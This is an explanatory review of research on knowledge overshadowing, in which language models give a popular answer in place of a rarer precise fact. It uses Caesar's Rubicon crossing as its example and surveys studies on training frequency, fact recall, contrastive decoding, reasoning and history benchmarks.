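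More recent work with corpus counts has given mixed results. *MemoReason* (2026) had OLMo-3-7B-Think answer questions about 100 documents, once with the real names and once with fictitious ones. If memory of the real names helps a model answer, replacing frequent names should lower its accuracy more than replacing rare ones. The correlation between the average frequency of a document's names and the drop in accuracy was −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.03, so there was no clear relationship. However, the model was given each document and did not need to recall much, and averaging over all the names may hide the effect of any one of them.

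*The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers in 96 categories from 105 models. The models largely agreed, with "Sahara" making up 99% of the answers in one category and "Everest" 96% in another. But the most common answer was also the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories. On average, the most common answer had a 63% share. That share would have been 12% if the models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency.

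This is strong evidence against the idea that models simply echo common words. It is weaker evidence against the idea that frequency drives recall, because a word's overall frequency differs from its frequency as the answer to a particular question. "Hammer", which made up 95% of the answers in its category, may appear in print less often than some other words for tools but still be the usual example of a tool. Similarly, a count of the word "Rubicon" would be a poor measure of how often writers discuss Caesar's arrival at the river, since many of them use the word only as a figure of speech.

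### How overshadowing develops during training

In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, which introduces the PhantomCircuit method, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tracked overshadowing across epochs (full passes through the training data). They trained Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on random-token statements with four shared tokens and one distinguishing token. The ratios of popular to rare statements were 5:1, 25:1 and 100:1, and the datasets contained 0.26, 2.6 or 26 million tokens. After each epoch, they tested the model on 500 popular and 500 rare prompts and calculated the same relative rate as Zhang and colleagues.

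In many of the runs, the rate climbed to nearly 100% early in training and eventually fell to zero. Huang and colleagues explain this by tracking how much of the training loss comes from the rare statements. At first the popular statements account for most of the loss, so most changes to the weights improve the model's predictions for those. Once the model has learned them, the rare statements make up a growing share of the remaining loss, and training begins to improve the predictions for those instead.

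Three factors changed the timing:

- Higher ratios brought overshadowing on sooner and also ended it sooner. With the dataset's size fixed, a higher ratio leaves room for fewer sets, so the model has fewer rare statements to learn.
- Larger models started to overshadow earlier, but they also recovered faster.
- Larger datasets also brought an earlier start, but recovery took more epochs because there were more rare statements to learn.

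The recovery creates a problem for the log-linear law. Zhang and colleagues report that they trained their models to convergence, for 40 epochs according to their appendix, yet their rates were still high. If R falls to zero with enough training, those rates depend partly on when training stopped. The law's constants would then describe one stage of learning. At a later stage the effect might even reverse, since Huang and colleagues found that models recovered faster at higher ratios.

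Huang and colleagues gave the models pairs of prompts that differ only in the distinguishing token and recorded how each component's activity differed between the two. They also estimated how much each connection contributed to the model's preference for the rare answer over the popular one. Removing the connections that contributed least left a much smaller network, called a circuit. They then examined the circuit's attention heads, the components that control how much each token draws on the others.

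As overshadowing declined, the circuit gained attention heads that gave more than a fifth of their attention to the distinguishing token, where a fifth would be an equal share of the five-token prompt. When overshadowing grew, some of these heads dropped out. In one model, the rare answer overtook the popular one at the layer that contained such a head. This supports the idea that an overshadowed model gives too little attention to the distinguishing words, although it doesn't show that the heads caused the change.

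Huang and colleagues also tried using a circuit to correct errors. For an invented statement about a "Shard Relic", the full model gave the popular answer a probability of 92%. In the pruned circuit, this fell to 2% and the probability of the rare answer rose to 51%. But they chose how many connections to keep by searching for the circuit that most favoured the rare answer, so some of this success came from the selection itself. They acknowledge that these corrections apply to single prompts and are not yet a general remedy.

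Developers may not be able to train a large model long enough to reach the recovery stage. Huang and colleagues suggest that overshadowing persists in such models because their training text is so large and varied that errors about rare facts never get enough correction. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) gives some support to this explanation. Models trained on a mixture of web text and invented biographies learned the biographies only if these made up a large enough share of the mixture. Below that share, longer training barely helped.

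More passes over the same documents can also reduce a model's recall of facts. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes further training of a one-billion-parameter Llama model for 100 epochs on documents about selected entities. Its predictions of the text improved and then levelled off, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five epochs and then collapsed. An entity's frequency best predicted whether a model learned updated facts about it at all. Models learned facts about frequent entities but soon lost them, and learned very little about rare ones.

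### Do larger models overshadow more?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models overshadow more, but the 2024 figures support this only weakly. Within the Pythia family, the average R is between 77.3% and 78.7% for the four smaller models and 82.1% for the largest. At 50:1 and 100:1, the smallest Pythia has a higher rate than the largest. Llama-2 is clearly worse than any of the Pythias, but it differs from them in design and training data as well as size. Larger models don't always have higher rates across families either. On the time questions, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J has a lower rate than the 2.8-billion-parameter Phi-2 at three of the four ratios.

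Huang and colleagues offer a possible explanation. If larger models enter and leave the overshadowing stage earlier, they will look worse than small ones when tested early in training and better when tested later. Their largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, so this may not hold at the scale of current commercial models.

The evidence that larger models recall more rare facts is much stronger. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on up to 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to accuracy. *Predictable Confabulations* also found that larger models recalled less famous papers. The median correctly recalled paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. In the controlled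 training experiments in *Data Mixing*, accuracy on the biographies rose sharply once a model passed a certain size.

These studies measure something different from R, however. Li counts correct answers and gives a wrong answer the same zero as "I don't know", so the score doesn't show whether a wrong answer was the famous one or an invention. R counts only the famous answers, relative to the model's recall of the popular fact. Suppose we asked a small and a large model who held Ariminum (the numbers are invented):

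| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| "Hortensius" | 5% | 30% |
| The famous line about the die | 10% | 60% |
| Some other answer | 85% | 10% |
| Recall of the line when it is correct | 40% | 95% |
| R | 0.25 | 0.63 |

The large model is six times as likely to be right, but its R is also two and a half times as high. It gives far fewer invented names, and it gives both the precise answer and the popular one more often. A study could settle the matter by reporting all of these rates for the same models.

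Li's method might also hide overshadowing. Li sorted the questions by difficulty by giving them to six models of increasing size, and dropped about 15% of them because a larger model failed where a smaller one had succeeded. Li treats that pattern as a sign that a question is ambiguous, which is probably often right, but the same pattern would appear if a more common fact overshadowed the correct answer in the larger model.

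It is well established, over a huge range of model sizes, that larger models recall more rare facts. It is still an open question whether they also give the popular answer more often *when they have learned the rare one*. The small experiments that suggest they do may have tested the models at an early stage.

### From token patterns to historical narrative

Popularity in the random-token experiments differs from the popularity of a historical story. In Huang and colleagues' data, a ratio of 100:1 means that 100 different prompts lead to the same answer. For Caesar, that would mean 100 different questions about the crossing, all answered with "the die is cast". Real retellings mostly repeat the same few statements, which may teach a model the story without teaching it to give that answer to every question about the crossing.

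Random tokens also have no meaning outside their set, so a model can learn the importance of one only from the single rare statement that contains it. The words "who held" occur in many other texts, which should make the Ariminum question easier than its random equivalent. However, when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented statements in ordinary English, it recovered more slowly than models had on random tokens. They attribute this to the greater complexity of natural language.

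Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested something closer to real questions about people. They invented 50 pairs of people. The members of each pair shared four facts and differed in one. They trained the last four blocks of layers in three existing models and varied how often the training text linked one of the shared facts to each person. A comparable case would be two officers who both served at Ravenna, but historians usually mention only one of them as serving there.

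Mentioning the fact shifted all three models towards the person whom the training text had linked to it more often, and the shift grew as the exposure became more unequal. At the highest dose, the effect was nearly nine times as large in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2. Tong and colleagues controlled the exposure, so this is good causal evidence that frequency shifts a model's preferences. But they measured the relative likelihood of the two names, so the results don't show how many answers would have changed from right to wrong.

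The experiments above don't cover popular versions that are false. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that appeared with both right and wrong solutions. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent rule and were as common as the right ones, the models generally didn't prefer the right ones. When 60% of the solutions were wrong in this consistent way, the models preferred the wrong one in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. A model that matched the training frequencies perfectly would rank the more common answer first every time, so these results don't show that the models exaggerated the imbalance.

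Random errors affected the models less than consistent ones did. With four different random errors for every correct solution, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct one 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would predict. A popular version of history is usually a consistent error, since its retellings agree with one another. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on equal numbers of true and altered paragraphs again showed no preference for the true ones.

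Even so, swapping names throughout an encyclopedia is very different from testing a legend against a detail in Plutarch. A closer test would continue training an open model on a varying number of passages about Hortensius, keep the number of retellings of the crossing fixed, and ask the Ariminum question at each step. Applying the log-linear law to the result would still require a value for P, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet measure the popularity of real-world knowledge precisely. For the Rubicon, researchers would first have to decide whether a passing mention of the river counts as a retelling of the story.

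## When a model knows the precise fact but gives the common answer

A model that fails to name Hortensius may never have learned that he held Ariminum, or it may have learned this and still given another answer. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish these failures, but an experimenter can do so by asking for the fact directly and then asking a question that depends on it. Suppose a model answers "Hortensius" when asked whom Caesar sent ahead to occupy Ariminum, but then answers that nobody on Caesar's side held the town when he reached the Rubicon. The model had learned the fact but did not use it to answer the second question.

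### Which river is longer?

*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) ran this kind of test with numbers. The researchers tested ten open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters on ten kinds of comparison, including river lengths, mountain heights and city populations. They asked each model for the length of each river and, separately, which of two rivers was longer. A model contradicts its own figures if it puts one river at 900 km and another at 600 km but picks the second as longer.

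Each pair of names appeared in 12 prompts. Three wordings asked for the larger item and three for the smaller, and each wording was used with the names in both orders. Ranking the pairs by the models' own figures gave the correct order much more often than asking the models to compare them directly. The smallest models did barely better than chance on the direct comparisons, even though their figures often implied the right answer.

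Some of this gap may come from steps that Lehmann and colleagues applied to the figures but not to the comparisons. They asked for each figure in three wordings and kept the answer in which the model was most confident. When a reply contained several numbers, their software took the one closest to the truth.

That objection doesn't apply to the biases they found, because they measured those within the comparisons themselves. They looked at three cues that have nothing to do with a model's figures:

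- **Order of mention.** A model may favour whichever name comes first, or whichever comes second.
- **Popularity.** A model may pick the better-known item, which Lehmann and colleagues judged by page views.
- **Co-occurrence.** A model may pick the item whose name tends to appear near words such as "tallest". By this measure the Red Fort, at 33 metres, looks taller than the 266-metre Colonius tower.

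These cues often point to the right answer, since people write more about the longest rivers and the highest mountains. Lehmann and colleagues therefore selected a set of comparisons in which each cue was right half the time, independently of the others. They divided a model's accuracy when a cue was right by its accuracy when the cue was wrong. A ratio of 1 means the cue made no difference.

Order had the largest effect of the three cues in every model. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured, a ratio of almost 2. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for co-occurrence. A ratio of 1.25 could mean an accuracy of 75% when the more famous item was the right answer and 60% when it was not.

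The popularity effect is small but real, whereas Hu and colleagues found no general preference for famous scientists. The two results are compatible because fame is a reasonable clue to size, so a model can learn to associate them, but a poor clue to which of two physicists won a particular prize.

Larger models did better mainly because they used their figures more. Two mid-sized models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, had more accurate figures than some much larger models but did worse on the comparisons. For the smallest models, a simple statistical formula based only on the three cues predicted the choices better than the models' own figures did. The 32-billion-parameter models tended to follow their figures when the gap between the two numbers was wide, when rough figures are least likely to give the wrong answer. The size of the gap hardly affected whether the smallest models followed theirs.

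### Facts that are stored but not recalled

The river test requires a model to combine two facts, but a model can also fail to produce a single fact that it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each fact. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the fact and asked it to continue the passage or answer a question about what came next. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage. Two asked for the item that came later in the passage, and two, called reverse questions, asked for the earlier one.

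By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of those. They failed most often on rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

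The definitions exaggerate the difference between storage and recall. A fact counted as stored if the model usually got either of two tasks right, but as recalled only if it usually got all four questions right. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task or question, it would appear to have stored 99% of the facts and to recall only 66%, even though all were equally hard. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the distortion is probably smaller.

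Better evidence comes from multiple-choice versions of the questions. Without answer options, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reverse ones. When Calderon and colleagues offered four options, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones for any of the 13 models. The models could recognise answers that they often failed to produce. Recall therefore seems to be a serious problem for these models, though its exact size depends on the definitions.

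A model could therefore complete Plutarch's passage with the name Hortensius but fail to give that name when answering a question that starts from the Rubicon. But Calderon and colleagues don't report how often the wrong answers were the popular ones, so their results cannot show that the famous story causes such failures.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, searched inside eight smaller open models for correct answers the models had failed to give. A model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which word each layer favours. When a model answered wrongly, a trained detector identified the start of the right answer in the middle layers in 27–31% of cases, compared with 10–15% for a control detector trained on random labels.

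Ruscio and Thompson also examined the final layer, where the model selects its output. In 67–82% of failures, the model's average state across all the questions already favoured the wrong answer over the right one, and this preference was correlated with how common a word was. Yet frequency-driven recall seems to explain few of the failures, because removing the part of the final state most associated with word frequency made the right answer win in only 2–5% of them. Raising the support for the right answer to the level typical of the model's successes made its first token win in 83–92%.

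The second change is not a remedy, because the experimenter has to know the answer to make it. Even with that change, most of the full answers were still wrong. The result suggests that weakening common words in general would rarely be enough to bring out "Hortensius", and that something would also have to strengthen the evidence for that name.

### The Moses illusion

People make a similar mistake. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most answer "two", including many who know that the Ark was Noah's. In the original study, by Erickson and Mattson, people who had the relevant knowledge still fell for such questions 52.3% of the time (reported in Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020, *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*). The mistake depends on the false name being similar to the true one, and it disappeared when the question named Nixon instead of Moses.

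A common explanation is partial matching, in which people compare only some of the words with what they remember. The words "animals", "each kind" and "Ark" match the story well enough. Knowledge overshadowing is much the same idea applied to language models.

The comparison is limited because the Moses question has a false premise, so the best reply is to reject the premise, whereas the Ariminum question has an answer. Language models have also changed quickly. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) included the Moses question in its tests and reported that GPT-4 no longer made the intuitive errors of earlier models.

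### Contrastive decoding

If a model neglects the words that distinguish a question, one remedy is to measure what those words contribute and amplify it. Zhang and colleagues designed a method called CoDA that does this while the model is generating its answer, without any further training. For the Ariminum question, it would work as follows:

1. CoDA hides one token of the question at a time. Hiding "Ariminum" gives "Who held ___ when Caesar reached the Rubicon?"
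2. The model predicts the next token for both the full and the masked question. CoDA discards any candidate with less than 1% of the probability of the leading one.
3. CoDA compares the two predictions. If hiding a word changes them very little, the model is probably neglecting that word. CoDA also checks whether any candidates survive the cut only when the word is visible, a sign that the word still carries some useful information.
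4. Once CoDA has found a neglected word, it gives each candidate a new score, log p(candidate | full question) − log p(candidate | masked question). The candidate with the highest score becomes the output.

Suppose "Caesar" has a probability of 0.70 with "Ariminum" hidden and 0.60 with it visible, while "Hortensius" rises from 0.01 to 0.05. (These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that each name is one token.) An ordinary model that picks the most likely answer outputs "Caesar". CoDA gives "Caesar" a score of ln(0.60/0.70), or −0.15, and "Hortensius" a score of ln(0.05/0.01), or 1.61, so it picks "Hortensius".

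CoDA favors the candidate that gains most from the hidden word, even if that candidate is wrong. If the word "Ariminum" raised the probability of "Pompey" from 0.01 to 0.08, CoDA would pick Pompey. It also can't pick an answer to which the model assigns almost no probability. In this example, "Hortensius" would need a probability of at least 0.006 with the full question to remain a candidate.

Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on two models from 2023, Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7b, using three datasets. They created one of these, Overshadow, whose tasks include dating invented events and completing random-token statements. MemoTrap's tasks require the model to follow instructions that depart from familiar text, such as ending "Actions speak louder than" with "thoughts". In NQ-Swap, the model reads a sentence with the true answer replaced by another name and has to give the replacement.

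The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one, first when the model always chose the most likely token and then with CoDA.

| Task | Llama-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Overshadow: dates of events | 41.4 → 65.0 | 39.5 → 61.2 |
| Overshadow: random tokens | 20.8 → 46.8 | 21.6 → 49.5 |
| MemoTrap: proverbs | 28.8 → 41.9 | 31.3 → 42.5 |
| MemoTrap: translation | 47.5 → 56.2 | 49.4 → 58.6 |
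| MemoTrap: hate speech prevention | 9.0 → 16.0 | 14.0 → 22.0 |
| MemoTrap: history of science | 33.4 → 38.9 | 36.7 → 43.7 |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5 → 26.8 | 12.6 → 27.7 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise these results as improvements of 27.9% on Overshadow, 13.1% on MemoTrap and 18.3% on NQ-Swap. Those figures are percentage points, and each is the best single result for its dataset. On MemoTrap the average gain was just under 9 points for both models. CoDA's 18.3-point gain on NQ-Swap more than tripled Llama-2's score, but the model still got almost three-quarters of the questions wrong.

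Only Overshadow tests whether a model can recall a less common fact it has learned. MemoTrap's proverbs and NQ-Swap put the required answer in the prompt, so they test whether the model follows the prompt over its memory. CoDA had little effect on general tests. With it, Llama-2's score fell from 42.7% to 41.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, and rose from 56.0% to 56.3% on TriviaQA.

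CoDA should help with the Ariminum question if the model has stored Hortensius's name but gives the town too little weight. The gains are likely to be smaller than on Overshadow, for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues found that CoDA worked less well as the popular statements became more dominant, and the Rubicon story is very dominant. The standard version also hides only one token at a time. If it hides "Ariminum", "Who held" still suggests a question about who controlled a place, so the comparison would understate what the whole phrase contributes.

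### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before answering. This was once used mainly for mathematics and programming, but it also helps models recall facts.

In the river test, reasoning raised the accuracy of three Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 percentage points, and raised the agreement between their comparisons and their own figures by about the same amount. In the two larger models, the effects of order, popularity and co-occurrence became negligible. Lehmann and colleagues had expected agreement to be closer to perfect, since a model only had to write down two numbers and compare them. In the sample of reasoning they read, models often seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.

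Reasoning can help by changing what a model recalls, as well as by making it use what it recalls. Asked directly for the heights, the largest Qwen3 model gave 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 for Grand Colombier, which would have led to the wrong answer about which was lower. While reasoning about that question, it put them at about 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly chose Mount Davis, which is actually 979 metres high.

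Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped more with single facts. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of those it had apparently not stored. This difference supports their measure of storage, even if that measure is flawed. Reasoning helped most with rare facts. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still could not recall 11–12% of all the facts in the test.

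In experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash, *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found two reasons why reasoning helps even with questions that need only one fact. One is the extra computation. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, the model scored 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% when its reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and 27.9% with its real reasoning.

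The other cause is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered wrongly without reasoning, but got it right after listing the earlier kings. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the recalled facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave it the rest with reasoning switched off. This restored most of the benefit of reasoning, measured by whether at least one of many attempts was right.

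False facts recalled during reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, but only 26.4% were right when at least one was false. Part of that gap arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the recalled facts and the answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question. Selecting only attempts that recalled facts and got them all right would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. The paper reports this 3.4-point gain as 12.2%, which is the relative increase.

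Reasoning has not always helped with overshadowing. Zhang and colleagues asked their two models from 2023 to reason step by step, and accuracy on the date questions in Overshadow fell by 1.0 and 2.5 points. Those models were not specifically trained to reason, so the newer results are a better guide to current systems.

Reasoning should help a model answer the Ariminum question if it has stored Plutarch's account. It might recall the dinner party in Ravenna, then the officers sent ahead, then their commander's name. But it could just as easily recall the riverbank, the hesitation and the die, and give the popular version. Checking the reasoning for false statements would not prevent this, since a model can reach the wrong answer from facts that are all true but relevant to a different question.

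### Rewording the question

Rewording can reduce the Moses illusion. When Erickson and Mattson put the name first, as in "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether the statement was true, the error rate was 26.5% instead of 52.3%. Because they changed both the word order and the task, the true-or-false format may explain some of the improvement.

Ordinary rewording appears to have a small average effect on language models. Calderon and colleagues asked their questions both in wording close to the Wikipedia text and in more natural wording, and found no significant difference in 104 statistical comparisons. But an average can hide changes in individual answers. Ruscio and Thompson found between 18 and 45 cases per model in which the model answered a question correctly with one layout and instruction but failed with another. Copying the model's internal state from the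 successful version into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the layers, usually restored the first token of the right answer, while copying it from a different question rarely did.

Wording has a much larger effect when the question takes a false claim for granted. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models on false claims at five levels of presupposition. Without reasoning, the accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 72.7% at the lowest level to 15.5% at the highest. With a medium amount of reasoning, it fell from 78.8% to 29.6%. The accuracy of the largest Qwen3 model in the test fell less, from 78.9% to 52.9% with reasoning.

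The question "Ariminum: who held it when Caesar reached the Rubicon?" puts the town first without adding information. If a model is giving the town's name too little weight, it should answer this version somewhat better than the original. It should do better still on "Which officer had Caesar sent ahead to hold Ariminum?", but that question gives away part of the answer, and someone who knows only the popular version would not think to ask it. A question such as "Why did Caesar begin the civil war by crossing the Rubicon?" should lead to worse answers, because it assumes the claim that Badian disputed.

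Rewording can also help diagnose an error. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls an error a "semantic illusion" if the model gets at least one equivalent wording right, and a "confabulation" if it answers all of them wrongly without expressing uncertainty. The distinction is useful, but a single lucky guess can change the label from confabulation to semantic illusion. A model with a 5% chance of guessing Hortensius on each wording would have a 64% chance of getting at least one of 20 right. For the Ariminum question, a tester should therefore ask each wording several times and require a majority of right answers, as Calderon and colleagues did.

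### Permission to say "not known"

The simplest remedy is to tell a model that it may decline to answer, though this doesn't help people much when a question triggers the Moses illusion. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted like the Moses question. They warned the students that some questions had no answer and included "can't say" among the choices every time. The students still chose the tempting answer to 49% of the distorted questions. Some may not have known the facts, since a separate group got only about 70% right when asked directly for the key names. In later experiments, offering money for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly.

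A model can decline a doubtful answer only if it has some internal signal of the doubt, and that signal may not affect its output. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) studied a small model trained on classical Chinese texts. Invented historical events were much harder for the model to predict than real ones, by a factor of about 2.4 on a standard measure, so it had learned to distinguish them. Yet it used more expressions of uncertainty on questions it could answer than on those it could not. Such expressions are often stylistic in classical Chinese prose. The model had been trained only to predict text, and later training can teach a chatbot to use these expressions differently.

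Zhang and colleagues asked their two older chatbots whether they were confident in the answer they were about to give. The chatbots' replies predicted errors with an accuracy of at most 5.3% on any task. CoDA's check for neglected words was 18.1% to 53.3% accurate, which is far better but would still miss many errors.

These results suggest that permission to say "not known" would do little to correct an overshadowed answer about Ariminum. A model that has confused the question with the famous story can give a familiar, well-supported answer, and nothing obvious would lead it to say "not known" instead. Permission should help more if the model has never learned about Hortensius and would otherwise invent an officer, though its answer would then be incomplete rather than false.

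The date of the crossing is a better candidate, but the instruction would have to allow a partial answer, such as "probably the night of 10 to 11 January, but no ancient source gives the date". If the model had to choose between giving a date and saying "I don't know", it would have to leave out either the best estimate or the doubt about it.

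## Tests on historical questions and common misconceptions

Questions about rivers, scientists and invented facts suit experiments because researchers can easily list the right answers. History is harder to test, and few researchers have checked whether models answer questions like the Rubicon ones with a well-known story instead of the precise answer. The closest published test is a short quiz about who discovered what in mathematics.

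### Mathematical results with the wrong names

Mathematicians often name a result after someone who was not the first to find it. In 1996 Keith Luoma published nine questions about such results in *The Mathematical Gazette*, and the obvious answers are wrong or incomplete. The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, describes how a lecturer gave the quiz to ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023 to show students that such programs repeat the misconceptions in their training text. The lecturer asked it to reply in one short sentence.

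| Question | ChatGPT in 2023 | Luoma's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who discovered Cramer's rule? | Gabriel Cramer | Colin Maclaurin, before Cramer published it in 1750 |
| When did Gaussian elimination first appear in print? | In the early 19th century, from Gauss | About 1,800 years before Gauss |
| Who discovered Horner's method? | William George Horner | Chin Chiu Shao, in a simple form, in the 13th century |
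| Who first published Simpson's rule? | Thomas Simpson, in 1743 | James Gregory, in 1668 |
| Who originated the Taylor series? | Brook Taylor, in 1715 | James Gregory |
| Who solved the Pell equations? | Brahmagupta, and later Fermat | Lagrange |
| How did L'Hôpital obtain his rule? | From letters by Johann Bernoulli | Bernoulli sold him the rights to his research |
| Did Pascal discover Pascal's triangle? | No, people in China and Persia knew it earlier | Yes, but he was not the first |
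| When did people discover the Pythagorean theorem? | Before Pythagoras, at an unknown date | Much the same |

ChatGPT gave the obvious wrong answer to the top five questions in the table. These errors closely resemble answering "alea iacta est" when asked what Caesar said. For example, "Thomas Simpson" would be correct if the question asked who Simpson's rule is named after, but it asked who first published the rule. Gregory published it 42 years before Simpson was born.

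The errors are consistent with knowledge overshadowing, but the quiz can't confirm it because the lecturer did not check whether ChatGPT had learned about Gregory's work. Asking ChatGPT directly what Gregory published in 1668 would have helped settle that.

ChatGPT did better on Pascal and Pythagoras, probably in part because writers often repeat those two corrections, while few people outside the history of mathematics mention Gregory's claim to Simpson's rule. All nine corrections had been in print since at least 1996, so their age can't explain the difference. The wording may also have helped, since "Did Pascal discover the Pascal triangle?" hints that he may not have. Asking "Did Simpson discover Simpson's rule?" would show how much the hint matters.

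Nine questions, each asked once to one program, are too few to estimate an error rate. The quiz also has no questions in which the famous name is the right answer, so a program that rejected every name would do well on it. The wording doesn't always determine what counts as correct. ChatGPT's "no" about Pascal and Luoma's "yes" agree on the facts and differ only on whether rediscovering something counts as discovering it. In the question about the Pell equations, "solved" could mean finding solutions in particular cases or proving a general method.

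### Expert questions about 600 societies

A much larger test covers subjects on which most people have heard no story. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024) turned part of the Seshat Global History Databank into about 36,000 multiple-choice questions for *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*. Seshat records what scholars know about past societies, such as whether they had writing, which weapons they used and who could hold office. The questions cover more than 600 societies, mostly between the Neolithic period and the Industrial Revolution.

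One question is whether the people of Bronze Age Latium, the region around Rome, had shields between 1800 and 900 BC. The options are "present", "inferred present", "inferred absent" and "absent", where "inferred" means the evidence is only indirect. The right answer is "present", because archaeologists have found "double shields" in men's graves. Hauser and colleagues gave the models this question and its answer as a worked example. Few other tests require a model to separate what the evidence shows from what scholars infer, which a good answer about the date of Caesar's crossing must also do.

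Hauser and colleagues tested seven models in August 2024. Because 47% of the right answers are "present", they used balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on each of the four kinds of right answer. A program that always chose "present" would score 25%, the same as random guessing. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 46.0%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored lowest, at 33.6%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page gives ordinary accuracy for the same seven models. GPT-4 Turbo answered 53% of the questions correctly, only about six points more than a program that always chose "present".

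Trouble with the "inferred" options explains only part of this. When Hauser and colleagues used only the categories "present" and "absent", the best model, GPT-4o, scored 63.2%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The prompt may have lowered the models' scores because it defines the answer letters inconsistently. The general instructions in the paper's appendix pair the letter B with "absent", C with "inferred present" and D with "inferred absent". The questions pair B with "inferred present", C with "inferred absent" and D with "absent". The worked examples use the same pairings as the questions, so the models probably did too, but some correct judgements may have counted as errors.

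Some of the official answers are also debatable. One item asks whether the ideology of the later Roman Empire, from AD 285 to 394, encouraged people to provide public goods. The databank's answer is "inferred absent", but according to its explanatory note, the emperor and ruling class still provided urban infrastructure, while the ideal had weakened among other elites. Experts had reviewed about 14,000 of the 36,000 answers, and Hauser and colleagues expect such reviews to change fewer than 5%.

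The scores varied by region, but not in line with how much has been written about each. GPT-4 Turbo scored 49.2% on Latin America, 44.4% on Europe, 42.6% on sub-Saharan Africa and 38.0% on Oceania. Among Seshat's 35 smaller areas, it did best on Susiana in south-western Iran (54.1%) and worst on the coast of Ghana (25.2%, no better than chance). It scored 42.2% on Latium, the region around Rome, which was below its overall average even though historians have written more about Rome than about almost anywhere else.

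That is weak evidence against the idea that more writing about a place always means better answers, because the questions about Latium run from the Bronze Age through many centuries less famous than Caesar's, and questions about different places are not equally hard. Questions about different periods also differ in difficulty. GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.3% on the period from 8000 to 6000 BC and 38.7% on the period since AD 1500, but many questions about very early societies are easy to work out. One is whether fiction existed in writing between 7800 and 7200 BC, which a model can answer "absent" from the rough date when writing began, without any other information about the society.

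Models may extrapolate from prominent history, so that a model with little information about an obscure kingdom answers with what was true of a famous one. Complexity Science Hub, the institute that led the work, suggests something similar in its announcement, *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?*, which says that the training data "may overemphasize certain historical narratives". The paper compares scores across regions, periods and topics, but it does not test this explanation and leaves the link between training data and accuracy to future work.

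The databank codes the same characteristics for many societies, so a researcher could at least partly test for extrapolation by checking whether each wrong answer about, say, an early Egyptian dynasty would have been right for a later, better-known one. If the errors matched the better-known society more often than chance would predict, that would be good evidence of extrapolation. Until someone does this, the low scores show that models in 2024 lacked a great deal of specialist knowledge, but not that they substituted famous history for it.

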